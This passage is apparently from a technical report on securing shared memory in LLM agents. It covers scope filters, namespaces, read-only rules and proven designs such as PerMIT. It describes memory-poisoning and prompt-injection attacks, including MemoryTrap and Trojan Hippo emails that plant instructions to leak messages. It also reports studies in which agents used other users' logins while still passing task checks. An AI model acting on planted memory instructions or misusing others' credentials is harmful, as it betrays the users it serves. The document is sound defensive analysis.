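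If a write arrives without an owner, the harness should refuse it and never treat the empty field as the widest scope. A job that merges notes from different users has no single owner to record for the result, so it should either process each user separately or leave the result for the operator to release.

### Filtering by scope before the similarity search

For Ana's request, the harness should search only the records her session may read: system records, her team's and her own. Without this filter, the search returns whatever text is closest to the request, regardless of whose it is.

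In *Whose Credential Is It?*, So, Liu and colleagues (2026) put 763 logins from 99 simulated users into one shared store as notes. The users and their accounts came from AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps such as Amazon and Gmail. For each of 414 tasks, the harness fetched the five closest notes. For 84.7% of the apps the tasks required, those notes included another user's credential. Across 54 combinations of note style, query and search method, this exposure rate ranged from 28.9% to 99.6%. Only partitioning the store by user eliminated the exposure.

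Like late tag checks, filtering after the search can leave Ana with no results, because Ben's records may fill every place in the list. Lin and colleagues report that in MemLeak, a study with synthetic users, partitioning the store, filtering on ownership, or checking the owner of each returned record could each stop one user's entries from reaching another. A late check can therefore be enough if secrecy is the only concern. *AIM* (2026), a memory framework for several agents and users, applies the restriction inside the search index, so another user's private records are never candidates.

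The filter also has to cover every route to the records. *Structured Belief State and the First Precision-Aware Benchmark for LLM Memory Retrieval* (2026) found that the product AgentMemory failed its test of isolation between users, and a later issue report traced missing scope checks to the shared search function. In MemClaw, Margalit and colleagues found no leakage between groups when they tested search, but someone who knew a record's identifier could fetch it directly by a route that checked only the customer account. An agent in one group could therefore read records that belonged to another group of the same customer. The operator fixed the fault during the study. Three of the five authors work for the company Caura.ai, so it is to their credit that they reported the fault.

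Edits and deletions by identifier need the same care. Munirathinam's review interface changes a record only if both the record's identifier and its owner match. If either is wrong, the caller gets the same generic error and cannot learn from it which records exist.

A scope filter is only as good as the scope field it reads, which is why that field belongs in the record's keyed tag.

### Namespaces, databases and keys

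If all records are in one table, a single query that omits the user filter can expose every user's records. Separate partitions limit the damage from such a bug. A partition can be a namespace (a labelled section of a shared store), a separate database, or a set of records encrypted under its own key. The protection depends on whether the session's credentials open more than one partition. Two databases behind the same password protect against an accidental query to the wrong one, but not against an attacker who has the password.

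AWS recommends partitioning by session, user, customer, agent or group, depending on the workload. In AgentCore, the developer writes a namespace template such as

`/support-agent/{actorId}/preferences`

and the service replaces `{actorId}` with the current user's identifier at each call. Deliberately shared material gets a namespace of its own, such as `/support-agent/shared/product-knowledge`. AWS then advises giving each agent a dedicated role whose access policy allows only the namespace prefixes it needs. If the agent constructs a path outside those prefixes, the authorisation layer denies the request.

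This leaves a gap for the purchasing assistant. AWS describes one role for each agent, and the assistant's role must cover both Ana's namespace and Ben's because it works for both. If a bug put Ben's identifier into the path during Ana's session, the path would still begin with an allowed prefix, so the policy would allow the request. Keeping Ana's memory separate from Ben's therefore depends entirely on the harness supplying the right identifier. The company could close the gap by starting each session with temporary credentials that cover only that user's namespace and the shared ones.

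AWS also suggests an alarm for attempts to retrieve memory across namespaces. That alarm would be more informative if each session had its own credentials, because the authorisation layer would then refuse every attempt to retrieve another user's memory.

Encryption keys work in a similar way. If the harness can obtain only Ana's key during her session, a query that wrongly returns R4 yields unreadable bytes. However, the service that releases keys has to verify the login itself rather than rely on the harness to identify the user. The embeddings need the same protection as the text because they carry information about its content.

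### Making system records read-only to the agent

If the agent can write to system memory, anyone who can talk to it can try to change the rules. Ana might say, "Remember that payments need a second approver only above $50,000", and the model might edit R1. She might make this request innocently, for example because she misheard an announcement.

The reliable way to prevent this is to run the agent with credentials that can read system memory but cannot create, change or delete anything there. The operator edits R1 through a separate tool with its own login. The agent can still pass on Ana's request, and the operator decides whether the limit has really changed. A prompt instruction not to edit system records is much weaker, because the agent could still edit them if the model failed to follow the instruction.

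Background jobs need the same restriction. A consolidation job that reads users' notes and can write to system memory would reopen the indirect route that Biba's second rule closes. Any process that turns user notes into system rules is promoting them and needs explicit approval.

The read-only rule also has to cover whatever controls which rules take effect. An agent that cannot edit R1 could still point the harness to a different set of rules if it can edit the file that specifies where system memory is stored.

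### Labels and ranks in the prompt

After these steps, the harness pastes the selected records into a prompt. If it lists them together under the heading "Memories", the prompt gives the company's rule, Ana's preference and a stranger's web page equal standing. The harness should instead put operator rules in the system prompt and user memory in a separate, lower-priority block. It should also label each record with its owner and origin, and state that user memory cannot override the rules.

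So and colleagues measured how much such labels help. Under natural conditions, agents rarely used another user's credential, even when the prompt contained one. DeepSeek Flash did so in 0 of 60 runs with one style of note and 3 of 60 with another. To test the effect of the wording, the researchers then created a harder case by replacing the user's own login for one app in memory with another person's valid login. Seven models each attempted 35 tasks with five versions of the text. The totals below add up the results for each model.

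| Wording of the login | Runs that used the other person's account, of 245 | Lowest and highest model, of 35 |
|---|---|---|
| Listed as the user's record, no owner | 209 | 28–33 |
| Same, with an owner tag at the end of the line | 116 | 0–28 |
| Same, with the tag and a caution that some sessions were for other people | 47 | 0–23 |
| Note about an earlier session, no owner | 60 | 0–20 |
| Note about an earlier session, with the owner named in the sentence | 1 | 0–1 |

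The last two versions differ only in the names. Naming the owner cut misuse from 92 of 305 runs to 1, including two models' results from a second set of 30 tasks. A tag at the end of the line worked for some models and hardly at all for others. With the tag, Grok 4.7 never used the other account, while Claude Sonnet 5 still did in 28 of 35 runs.

Each model completed three to five fewer tasks when accurate notes included the owner's name. When the researchers wrote the wrong name in the note, much of the misuse returned, so the harness has to take the name from the login, as it does with the scope.

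In the version without owners, the agent changed the other person's account in 4 to 15 of 35 runs, depending on the model. Tests of whether the agent finished its task missed some of this. In 29 runs, the agent passed the official check while using someone else's account. In one of these, it ignored the owner tag, bought earbuds with the other person's saved card and passed all nine tests. A company that tests its assistant should therefore check whose account each call used as well as whether the order went through.

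The experiment concerned logins that belonged to the wrong user, so it is good evidence for naming owners. It is only indirect evidence for ranking scopes, because it did not test a conflict between a user's memory and a company rule.

### When both scopes share a prompt

Storing user and system memory separately does not stop the model from obeying user text once both are in the same prompt. Suppose Ana tells the assistant to remember that she may approve payments of up to $50,000 alone. The harness takes her identity from the login, saves the note in her namespace and leaves the system rule R1 unchanged. The storage controls have all worked, but the prompt in her next session contains both R1 and her note, and the model may follow either one. A label can mark which one should prevail, but the label is also just text in the prompt, so the model can still follow the wrong one.

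The company can enforce R1 without relying on the model. The payment tool can compare each amount with the limit in ordinary code and require a second approver above $10,000, whatever the prompt contains. A persuasive note can then, at worst, make the agent attempt a payment that fails. Any rule that a program can check should also be enforced in code.

Many rules are harder to turn into code. "Prefer suppliers with a good environmental record" depends on judgement, and a note in Ana's memory could sway that judgement without failing any check. One alternative is to keep untrusted text out of the prompt. In *PerMIT*, the model that plans and calls tools receives an opaque reference instead of an untrusted memory's text, and a separate model without tools reads the text. The planning model sees the content only after someone has confirmed it. This gives more protection than a label, but it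 treats everything the user typed as trusted, so it would not help with Ana's note about her own approval limit.

### Coding agents and MemoryTrap

Coding agents also have scopes, usually in the form of files. A personal instruction file in a developer's home directory applies to all of that developer's projects. A project file in the repository affects everyone who works on it. Some products also let an administrator install a file for the whole company. These files correspond to user, team and system scope, and each depends on a different safeguard.

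| File | Who can change it | What protects it |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | The developer, and any program running under his account | Care about which programs he runs |
| Project | Anyone whose changes reach the repository | Review of each change |
| Administrator's | The administrator | Ownership by an account that the developer's programs cannot use |

The risk from project files is the easiest to underestimate. A developer who downloads a stranger's repository also downloads its instructions, and an agent that ranks project files above personal ones would follow the stranger's instructions over the developer's when the two conflict.

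Claude Code keeps a memory file for each project. MemoryTrap, a weakness that Cisco disclosed and that has since been repaired, let malicious code in one project's software dependencies change the memory files of every other project on the machine, along with settings that apply to all of them. Content from one untrusted project could therefore spread to the developer's whole user scope.

The version Cisco tested also did not separate user memory from system instructions. It loaded the first 200 lines of a memory file into the system prompt, so an attacker's text had the same standing as the model's basic instructions. When the researchers planted a harmless instruction to begin every reply with a certain phrase, the agent always complied. When they planted more damaging text, it recommended storing a secret key in the project's source code and gave no security warning.

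In version 2.1.50, Anthropic removed user memories from the system prompt. OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface*, written by a member of the Cisco team, calls this the right fix for the attack path the team had found. The change restores the boundary between user memory and system instructions, but not the one between projects, because a program running under the developer's account can still edit the developer's memory files. According to Cisco, Anthropic regards this as intended. Anthropic treats the user's account on the machine, including the scripts that run under it, as fully trusted, and holds users responsible for vetting the software they install.

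That position is consistent with how desktop computers have long worked, and a malicious program with the developer's permissions could do plenty of harm without touching the agent. But it gives the output of any installed package the same integrity level as the developer's own notes. A company that wants more protection can run the agent and its installations under a separate account or in a container that cannot access the memory of other projects.

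Habler of Cisco concludes more broadly, in an interview with Help Net Security, that high-trust places such as the system prompt should be isolated from user-controlled data. HERMES copies its persistent memory into the system prompt, so by that standard it has the weakness that Anthropic removed.

### Sharing on purpose

If users' memories are kept completely separate, the agent must relearn for one user what it already learned for another. *Collaborative Memory* (Rezazadeh, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a system, designed at the consultancy Accenture, that lets users share some memories under changing permissions. The system stores each memory in either a private tier, visible only to the user it came from, or a shared tier. Each memory also carries a fixed list of the agents that contributed to it and the resources (databases, tools or documents) they consulted.

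When agent a serves user u at time t, the memories it may draw on are

M(u, a, t) = {m : A(m) ⊆ A(u, t) and R(m) ⊆ R(a, t)}

Here A(m) is the set of agents that contributed to memory m, and A(u, t) is the set of agents that user u may use at time t. R(m) is the set of resources consulted for m, and R(a, t) is the set of resources that agent a may consult at time t. Suppose a contracts agent has used the contracts database to answer Ben's question about Halden Print's discount. Ana's session can reuse the resulting shared memory only if she may use the contracts agent and the agent serving her may open that database. If the company withdraws her access to the contracts agent on Friday, her sessions lose the memory that day, because the condition uses current permissions rather than those in force when the memory was made.

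As printed, the condition does not refer to tiers, so the software needs a separate rule to exclude other users' private memories. A write policy determines what goes into each tier and can remove names or other sensitive details first.

Rezazadeh and colleagues ran three experiments.

- Five users with full access put overlapping questions to six specialist agents. Accuracy averaged above 90% with shared memory and was slightly lower without it. Sharing cut the number of calls to databases and tools by up to 61% when half the questions overlapped, and by up to 59% when three quarters did.
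- Four business roles with unequal access asked 200 questions. Sharing again reduced the number of calls. These questions had no reference answers, so the researchers could not measure accuracy.
- Five users repeated the same 100 science questions while the researchers first granted permissions and then revoked them. Accuracy rose and fell with access, and users reached only the agents and resources that they had permission for at the time.

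Some sharing saves enough calls to be worthwhile. The results are weaker evidence of security, because the users were simulated, nobody attacked the system, and the researchers acknowledge that a language model applying a policy can sometimes breach it.

The design also mainly controls who may read what. If Ben's session saved the criminal's account number for Northgate in the shared tier, the condition would let Ana read it, just as it would let her read the correct number. *PerMIT* makes a related criticism, that *Collaborative Memory* offers no formal guarantee against malicious memories.

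### Contamination without an attacker

Even honest and accurate notes can do harm in a shared store. *No Attacker Needed* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when an agent applies one user's reasonable convention to another user. In its example, a user tells a hospital's data agent that "last year" means the past 12 months, and the agent stores this. Another user then asks how many patients the hospital had last year, meaning the calendar year, and gets a wrong number with no sign of the error.

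Yang and colleagues wrote 34 conventions of three kinds:

- **Semantic** conventions give a term a special meaning, as with "last year".
- **Transformation** conventions change how the agent processes data, for example by rounding costs to whole numbers.
- **Procedural** conventions change the method, for example by counting each patient once when the next user wants every visit.

They paired each convention with up to three related tasks from later users, all of which the agent completed correctly without the convention in memory. They then added the convention and ran each task three times. The agents used GPT-4o, an older model. Two of the test sets, MIMIC-III and eICU, are hospital databases, where the agent writes code to answer questions and keeps its past questions and solutions as examples. The third simulates a Slack workspace where the agent sees everyone's full conversation history.

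The researchers also tried a defence called Sanitized Shared Interaction. Before the harness saves an interaction, a language model rewrites it to keep the facts and useful steps but drop personal preferences and local definitions. If the model can't separate the two, the harness saves nothing. The table gives the percentage of runs in which the convention changed a later user's result, before and after adding this defence.

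| Convention | MIMIC-III | eICU | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic | 59 → 28 | 89 → 63 | 83 → 0 |
| Transformation | 69 → 47 | 67 → 7 | 20 → 7 |
| Procedural | 44 → 41 | 64 → 50 | 67 → 7 |
| All | 60 → 41 | 71 → 33 | 57 → 6 |

Cleaning almost solved the problem in Slack, where the convention appeared only in conversation. In the hospital databases it often failed, because the stored solutions contained code. The cleaner deleted the sentence "round to the nearest whole number" but left the rounding function in the program, and the agent later copied the program. Procedural conventions were the hardest to remove because they shape the whole solution, so deleting a single line does not remove them.

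On eICU, 98% of the failures without cleaning were wrong answers, which a user would probably not notice. On MIMIC-III, whose database is more complicated, 41% of the failures produced no answer. These failures are less dangerous because the user can see that something has gone wrong.

The 57–71% range does not estimate how often this happens at work, because Yang and colleagues designed the conventions to cause errors and chose later tasks related to them. A typical pair of requests from Ana and Ben would be unrelated. Newer models, which the study did not test, might also be more careful about applying a colleague's definition.

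If the purchasing assistant saves a script that totals Ana's spending by project without delivery charges, and then reuses it for Ben, his total will be too low even if Ana's name has been removed from the record. Yang and colleagues suggest recording which user and task each stored item came from, checking it again before reusing it for another user, and generating new code from a cleaned description of the task instead of reusing the old code. For a store with two users, the simplest policy is to keep preferences, definitions and scripts in user scope, and to share only facts that mean the same to everyone, such as Northgate's delivery days.

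## Confirmation, endorsement and voting for untrusted records

Keeping preferences and definitions in user scope protects Ana from Ben's conventions, but some records are useful outside the place they came from. Suppose Ana's sessions show that Northgate refuses orders after noon on Fridays. Ben would order earlier if his sessions could read that record. The assistant also needs an account number from outside the company before it can pay a new supplier.

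### The price of strict separation

*Trojan Hippo Bench* (Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2026) measured what an email assistant loses when its memory excludes untrusted content. In the attack, a criminal sends one email containing a hidden instruction, which enters the assistant's memory when it reads the inbox. Weeks later, when the user mentions a sensitive topic such as taxes, the assistant emails the user's message to the criminal.

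A search program kept rewriting the attack emails to beat each defence. The table gives the results for Gemini 3.1 Pro with a searchable memory, after 100 harmless sessions. Each attack rate comes from 60 runs. The usefulness scores are averages across seven kinds of task, from recalling a fact to answering an email using earlier notes.

| Defence | Successful attacks | Usefulness, arithmetic mean | Usefulness, harmonic mean |
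|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 99 | 99 |
| Save only the user's own messages | 5% | 89 | 70 |
| Save nothing from a session that read outside text | 5% | 71 | 0 |
| Cut each record to 80 characters | 30% | 89 | 88 |
| Block sending in any session that touched outside text | 0% | 71 | 0 |

The harmonic mean of the seven success rates u₁ to u₇ is 7 ÷ (1/u₁ + … + 1/u₇), or 0 if any rate is 0. A defence that makes one kind of task impossible therefore scores 0. For example, blocking all sending after the assistant has read the inbox stops the attack, but it also stops the assistant from answering an email it has just read.

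Even the 0% result depends on correct code. *PerMIT* reports that when the blocking rule was rerun, two of 20 attacks succeeded against the model GLM-5 with each of two types of memory. The benchmark's email search tool marked the session as untrusted in one part of the program, but the sending tool checked a different part, which had not been updated. The logs do not prove that planted memories caused those emails, but they show that a proof about a policy offers no protection when the program applies the policy only in some places.

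### What a promotion has to settle

Promoting a record can widen its scope, raise its authority, or both. Sharing Ana's note about Friday orders with the team widens its scope but doesn't let it affect payments. Letting R3 determine who gets paid raises its authority, even if only Ana's sessions read it.

Either change needs a decision by someone with authority over the new scope or use.

| Proposed promotion | Who decides | What the decision covers |
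|---|---|---|
| Northgate's Friday cut-off, from Ana's scope to the team's | Team steward | The exact sentence and the group that will read it |
| Account 4471, from a web page to a payment | Ana, ideally with the signed contract in front of her | The exact number and the tool that will receive it |
| "The limit is now $50,000", from Ana's scope to system scope | Operator | The exact new wording of R1 |

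After approval, the harness should save the text as a new record and log who approved it. Relabelling the old record would hide that its content came from a web page. *PerMIT* makes stored items immutable, and an approval creates a new copy while the original stays untrusted.

### Handles, a reader without tools, and a gate

*PerMIT*, a design by researchers at AWS AI Labs and Stony Brook University, lets a user promote an exact value for use with a specific tool. The planner, the model that chooses the tools, receives an opaque handle such as h3 in place of untrusted text until someone approves the text. A separate reader, which has no tools, searches the untrusted records.

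A handle's name depends only on the operations the planner has requested so far. A search that finds fifty records returns the same handle, say h3, as one that finds nothing or one in which the reader crashes. If an empty search gave a different reply, an attacker could steer the planner by planting or withholding a record, even if the planner never read it. The memory interface sends the planner only fixed acknowledgements, handles, fixed failure notices, the user's decisions, and the exact text of trusted records.

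The reader searches the store by writing small programs, because the store can be larger than a model's context window. It is instructed to copy each value word for word and cite the record it came from. Ordinary code then checks the format and confirms that the cited record exists, but does not compare the value with the record. A misled reader could therefore still return a wrong number and cite a real record.

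R3 would pass through the system like this.

1. Ana asks how to pay Northgate, and the planner calls the browser. The harness saves the page as untrusted and returns only an acknowledgement.
2. The planner requests a note on Northgate's payment details. The reader writes R3, the harness saves it as untrusted, and the planner receives h2.
3. Three weeks later, Ana types a request to pay Northgate $4,200. The planner requests Northgate's account number and receives h3, which stands for 4471.
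4. The planner calls the payment tool with the amount and h3. The amount passes because it matches what Ana typed, character for character. The handle triggers the gate, as every handle does, even when the hidden value is one that Ana has approved before.
5. The gate shows Ana the exact characters 4471, the name of the payment tool and her original instruction.
6. If she rejects the value, the planner learns only that she rejected it, and no money moves. If she accepts, the harness saves a new copy of 4471, approved for the payment tool, and makes the payment in the same step. R3 itself stays untrusted.

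The screen in step 5 shows background information in two separate areas. One contains facts that the harness recorded itself, such as the time and that the value came from a tool. The other, marked as unverified, contains names taken from the source, so a page that calls itself Northgate Paper can appear there under that name. The reader is not allowed to add its own commentary, which removes one way for an attacker to try to persuade Ana as she decides.

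If the reader finds several candidates, Ana first sees a list with short previews, also marked as unverified. Choosing from this list authorises nothing, since authorisation applies only to the exact value on the final screen.

### Action Integrity and Reasoning Integrity

The design comes with two theorems. Action Integrity concerns the values that reach sensitive tools. For every sensitive call to a tool t with an argument v, in every run and under any attack,

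v ∈ Typed or (v, t) ∈ Approved

Typed contains the exact values the user has typed so far. Approved contains the value and tool pairs the user has accepted, up to and including this call. The proof checks each possible route. A value the planner writes out must match something the user typed or something she approved for that tool, and any other value must pass the gate. So 4471 can get through only if Ana typed it or approved it for payments.

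Reasoning Integrity concerns what the planner does, including which tools it chooses. Take two runs, ρ₁ and ρ₂, with the same starting conditions, typed input, random choices and schedule, but with any differences at all in their untrusted content. Then

DT(ρ₁) = DT(ρ₂) ⟹ Beh(ρ₁) = Beh(ρ₂)

DT is the display transcript, a complete record of what the gate showed and what the user decided. Beh is the planner's behaviour, which consists of its memory operations, tool calls and replies. Suppose that in one run the criminal's page contains a hidden paragraph about paying Halden Print twice, and in the other run it doesn't. If Ana saw the same screens and made the same decisions in both runs, the planner's behaviour was also the same.

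The proof is by induction on the planners' steps. If the two planners have the same history, they choose the same next operation. The reply is a fixed token, a handle with a predictable name, or trusted text that is identical in both runs. Only a display could make the histories differ, and the displays are equal by assumption, so the histories still match at the next step.

Neither theorem guarantees that the planner behaves well. The attacker can still influence what appears on the screen, and any text Ana approves for the planner to read can affect its reasoning from then on.

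The researchers checked both theorems with Lean 4, a proof assistant that verifies each logical step. The checked version covers one user, runs of any length, any planner and any attack, whereas Louck's model checker searched only a small model. The researchers also used Lean to confirm that every handle triggers the gate, and they checked the rules for approving a batch of values separately from the full system. The rules for sharing between users, described below, have written proofs that were not checked in Lean.

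The Lean files are available on request until formal publication, so outside checking is still limited. A proof of this kind doesn't show that a company's harness follows the model. Both theorems assume that the harness labels sources correctly and displays values faithfully.

### Approvals that are wrong or last too long

Action Integrity also assumes that a user who accepts a value intends it for that tool. *PerMIT* defines trust by source and authorisation, and does not claim that a trusted value is correct. If Ana has never seen Northgate's real account number, 4471 looks as plausible to her as 2208. She may accept it because the invoice is due.

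Typing can have the same effect. The harness treats pasted text as untrusted, so an account number that Ana pastes from the criminal's page must pass the gate. If she types the number from the page by hand, the harness immediately treats it as trusted.

An approval also outlasts the task it was given for. Suppose Ana accepts 4471 for the payment tool when she orders $40 of paper samples. In December she asks the assistant to settle a $9,000 invoice. The planner can read its approved copy of 4471 and use it without a second confirmation, because the approval covers only the value and the tool, not the amount, invoice, purpose or date. Louck's system is stricter, since each authorisation works once and for one amount.

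Separate approvals can also combine in ways nobody reviewed. If a call contains two values that need confirmation, Ana may accept the account and reject the amount. The payment fails, but the account stays approved, which the screen shows. The planner could later pair the approved account with a different amount. Expiring approvals are only proposed as future work, and the proofs do not cover them.

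A company could reduce this risk without changing the theorems. If the payment tool took the payee, account, amount and invoice number as a single piece of text, an approval would cover only that exact payment. The tool would still have to refuse to pay the same invoice twice.

### PerMIT on the Trojan Hippo attacks

*PerMIT* placed attack emails from the benchmark in its untrusted store, then ran the agent in a later session. It also had the reader fill in an email address and tried to pass the result directly to the sending tool, which tested the gate even when the planner did not attempt to send anything.

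Five reviewers took Ana's place at the gate: one that accepted everything, an idealised one that always decided correctly, the agent's own model, and two small Qwen models. The table gives the harmonic mean of usefulness, with the attack success rate in brackets, both in percent.

| Setup | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GLM-5 | Kimi-K2.5 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary search, no defence | 82 (0) | 67 (10) | 54 (80) | 99 (20) |
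| Ordinary search, sending blocked after outside text | 0 (0) | 0 (0) | 0 (0) | 0 (0) |
| *PerMIT*, accepts everything | 96 (0) | 91 (10) | 90 (10) | 86 (0) |
| *PerMIT*, always decides correctly | 96 (0) | 91 (0) | 90 (0) | 86 (0) |
| *PerMIT*, agent's own model decides | 90 (0) | 87 (0) | 89 (0) | 79 (0) |
| *PerMIT*, Qwen-3.5-2B decides | 80 (0) | 77 (0) | 67 (0) | 73 (0) |
| *PerMIT*, Qwen-3.5-4B decides | 77 (0) | 78 (0) | 50 (0) | 80 (0) |

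The sample is small. The paper reports 20 cases per configuration for only one of the comparison defences, but all its attack rates are multiples of 5%, which is consistent with 20 cases each. With zero successes in 20 attempts, the 95% interval for the attack success rate is 0–16%. No attacks succeeded against three further models either, with any of the model reviewers.

The zeros in the table are better evidence that the handles work than that the reviewers do. Even when every request was accepted, no attack succeeded on Sonnet or GPT-5.4, and only about two in 20 succeeded on each of the other models. The model reviewers therefore had roughly four successful attacks to prevent across the table. In some cases the reader had already refused the attack or returned clean text, so the reviewer never saw anything harmful. On Sonnet, no attack succeeded even without a defence.

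*PerMIT* also tests against attacks that were easier to stop than they could have been. It leaves the search for emails that would fool its reviewers to later work, whereas Das and colleagues adapt their emails to each defence they test.

The system remained far more useful than under the blocking rule. Some scores were higher than those of the undefended system, probably because the reader searches more thoroughly than ordinary retrieval. The paper says that a fair comparison would need the same reader without a gate. Poor reviewers did reduce usefulness. With Kimi-K2.5, the larger Qwen model wrongly rejected 37 of 115 harmless requests, and the harmonic mean fell from 90 to 50. The smaller Qwen model did better there, so a company should test a reviewer with its own agent instead of assuming that a bigger one is safer.

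### Endorsements from other users

The shared version of *PerMIT* lets confirmations of an outside value accumulate on an entry that a user has agreed to publish. Each identity can endorse an entry once. After N endorsements for a particular tool, the entry becomes community-confirmed, and later users can use it with that tool without confirming it themselves. The tests used N = 10 and required endorsers from at least two groups of users.

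A disputed entry goes through the steps below instead of being deleted after one rejection, because an attacker could otherwise wipe out useful knowledge by rejecting everything.

1. The harness stops the promotion and flags the entry. People can still use it after confirming it personally.
2. Later users who need the entry, and who have not judged it before, form a panel of up to 31 as they come along.
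3. Twenty acceptances restore the entry, and twelve rejections remove it. With 31 votes, one of the two thresholds must be reached.

The protocol also limits how many disputes one identity can start and records which rejections panels overturn. But a removal does not cancel personal approvals given before the dispute. If Ana had personally approved 4471 beforehand, the operator would have to withdraw her approval separately.

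False identities are the obvious way to cheat. The protocol assumes a service that verifies identities, and it takes the number of false ones that get through as a given. Let f be that number, s the number of them that qualify for panels, and q the chance that an honest reviewer catches a harmful entry. With k panel seats and m acceptances needed to restore an entry, the chance that one attempt gets a harmful entry promoted is at most

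(1 − q)^(N − f) + Pr(at least m − s of k − s honest panel members accept it)

The first term covers an entry that nobody disputes. The attacker supplies f endorsements, so N − f honest reviewers must all miss the problem. The second covers an entry that a panel restores. With N = 10, f = 2, s = 1, k = 31, m = 20 and q = 0.6, the terms are

0.4^8 ≈ 0.07%
Pr(at least 19 of 30 accept) ≈ 0.83%

for a total of about 0.9%. A larger N shrinks only the first term, so a quorum of fifty would hardly help. If the attacker had ten false identities, the first term would be 1 and the guarantee would vanish.

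The result depends most on q, and 0.6 is an assumed value. If reviewers caught only 10% of false account numbers, the first term alone would be 43%. Reviewers would also tend to make the same mistakes if they all checked 4471 against the same false website. In *PerMIT*'s simulations, such correlated errors raised the risk.

The researchers simulated five billion promotion attempts, including some by attackers who adapted their tactics, and the success rate stayed within the bound each time. This supports the mathematics, but the simulation did not test how well real people spot a false record, because it set the reviewers' accuracy in advance.

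### Communities of up to 90 agents

A test with live models used simulated telephone support tasks. Groups of 12, 24, 60 or 90 agents solved problems, wrote down what they had learned and reviewed one another's entries, with no people involved. The test ran each group size once with each of three models.

The researchers submitted 12 harmful entries through the normal route, and none became community-confirmed (95% interval for the confirmation rate: 0–24%). The entries carried direct injection attacks, so the test gives little evidence about plausible false facts such as R3. It also didn't measure whether individual agents accepted or used a harmful entry before any promotion.

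To measure usefulness, the researchers gave new agents the shared knowledge and had them attempt each of 24 unfamiliar tasks twice. The table shows the average share of each task they completed with knowledge from 90 agents. The number of entries is in brackets.

| Model | No shared knowledge | All entries | Entries kept by *PerMIT* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 65% | 88% (71) | 80% (48) |
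| Kimi-K2.5 | 79% | 90% (66) | 89% (64) |
| GLM-5 | 96% | 100% (70) | 97% (45) |

Across all four group sizes, the gain over no shared knowledge was statistically clear for Sonnet and Kimi but not for GLM-5, which had little room to improve. Every model scored higher with the unfiltered entries than with the filtered ones, but the researchers did not test that difference statistically. They also did not compare the two collections under attack, so the filter's safety benefit is still unmeasured.

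The same experiment with banking tasks produced no detectable gain. Those agents could already look up what they needed in the bank's documents. By analogy, sharing should help Ben most with facts the company learns only by experience, such as Northgate's Friday cut-off, and less with the account number, which he can read in the contract.

The voting rules require many participants. A group of 12 agents could start a dispute but never finish one, because no panel could collect the required 20 acceptances. Ana and Ben could not reach ten endorsements either, so a steward at their company should approve each shared fact.

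### Voting over random subsets of records

Endorsement depends on reviewers. Sharma's second component, meant for false records that carry valid tags, compares several answers to the same question instead.

1. The harness fetches the m records closest to the question that have valid tags.
2. It draws k of them at random, and the model answers from those alone.
3. It repeats the draw and the answer until it has n answers.
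4. A judge model labels each answer correct, malicious or neither.
5. The harness returns an answer with the most common label.

A single false record will be missing from most of the draws, so it should lose the vote. Suppose the harness has 20 candidates, one of them malicious, and draws 5 for each of 5 answers. The chance of a clean draw is

C(19, 5) ÷ C(20, 5) = 11,628 ÷ 15,504 = 0.75

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Each draw therefore contains the malicious record with probability 0.25. In the worst case, the model repeats the false claim every time it sees it. The attacker then needs at least three contaminated draws out of five:

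exactly three: 10 × 0.25³ × 0.75² ≈ 0.0879
exactly four: 5 × 0.25⁴ × 0.75 ≈ 0.0146
all five: 0.25⁵ ≈ 0.0010

The total is 10.35%. In 450 trials on 15 false company policies, Sharma measured an attack success rate of 8.0% (95% interval 5.8–10.9%). In the test where the agent saved the false claim itself, voting cut the rate from 65.3% to 5.3%.

The proof assumes that an attack needs three malicious answers to succeed, but the procedure returns the most common of three labels. With two malicious answers, two labelled "neither" and one correct, the result depends on how the program breaks ties. If ties favoured the attacker, two contaminated draws could be enough, and the worst case would rise to about 37%. Requiring at least three matching labels would make the procedure match the proof.

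Voting on labels instead of exact wording lets far fewer attacks succeed. In one run of 15 scenarios with a smaller store, 93.3% of attacks succeeded when the vote counted exact wording, and 13.3% succeeded when it counted labels for the same answers. The false answers all gave the same figure in similar words, while honest versions of "I don't know" varied, so false answers could win the exact-wording vote even when they were a minority. The 13.3% was a lucky result, and the rate over 450 trials was 37.8%.

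The judge is harder to reproduce in a real company, where questions like Ana's don't come with a known correct answer and a known malicious one, as each of Sharma's scenarios did. Sharma does not explain how a live judge would recognise a malicious answer, and a judge that could do so reliably would make the vote unnecessary. A workable version might group the answers by the claim they make and return the most common one.

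### More malicious records, and a rival without a bound

The protection weakens quickly as an attacker adds records. The small store in the table held ten genuine records plus the malicious ones.

| Candidates | Malicious | Chance of a clean draw | Bound | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 75% | 10.4% | 8.0% |
| 20 | 2 | 55% | 40.2% | Not tested |
| 20 | 3 | 40% | 68.4% | Not tested |
| 11 | 1 | 55% | 41.5% | 37.8% |
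| 12 | 2 | 32% | 81.2% | 80.0% |
| 13 | 3 | 20% | 94.5% | 92.7% |

With three malicious records in the small store, the vote gives almost no protection. Keeping the bound near 10% takes about 19 more candidates for each malicious record, so an operator has to limit how many records one user can plant. Sharma suggests write quotas and near-duplicate checks. The vote doesn't factor in who wrote a record, so three notes from one account count as much as notes from three people. Louck's rule avoids this by requiring independent principals.

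Sharma also compared his vote with a simplified version of A-MemGuard, the method that looks for disagreement between memories. The simplified version answers each question once with memory and once without it. If the answers differ, it returns the one without memory. In the store with 20 genuine records and one malicious record, 3.8% of attacks succeeded against this version, compared with 8.0% against the vote. A-MemGuard has no proven limit on its failures, so nobody can say how much more often a cleverer attack would succeed.

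The 3.8% figure may also make the method look better than it is. The questions were about the policies of an invented company, which a model cannot know without memory. The check could therefore reject true policies along with false ones, and Sharma reports no usefulness score for it. In *PerMIT*'s tests, a different imitation of A-MemGuard only cut attacks on Kimi-K2.5 from 80% to 70% with searchable memory. Neither result comes from the original software, so it is still unclear which of the two methods works better.

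Random draws can also suppress true records. A claim found in only one of 20 candidates is missing from 75% of the draws, whether it is true or false. In the small store, voting lowered accuracy on ordinary questions from 90% to 85%. Sharma does not report this figure for the larger store, where each record appears in about half as many draws.

A company should therefore load R1 into every prompt and keep it out of the draw, or the model would produce most of the answers without the payment limit in the prompt. For R3, the vote would usually return no account number, since no other record contains one. That is better than paying 4471, but Ana would still have to take the number from the contract and approve it.

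## What the controls cost to run

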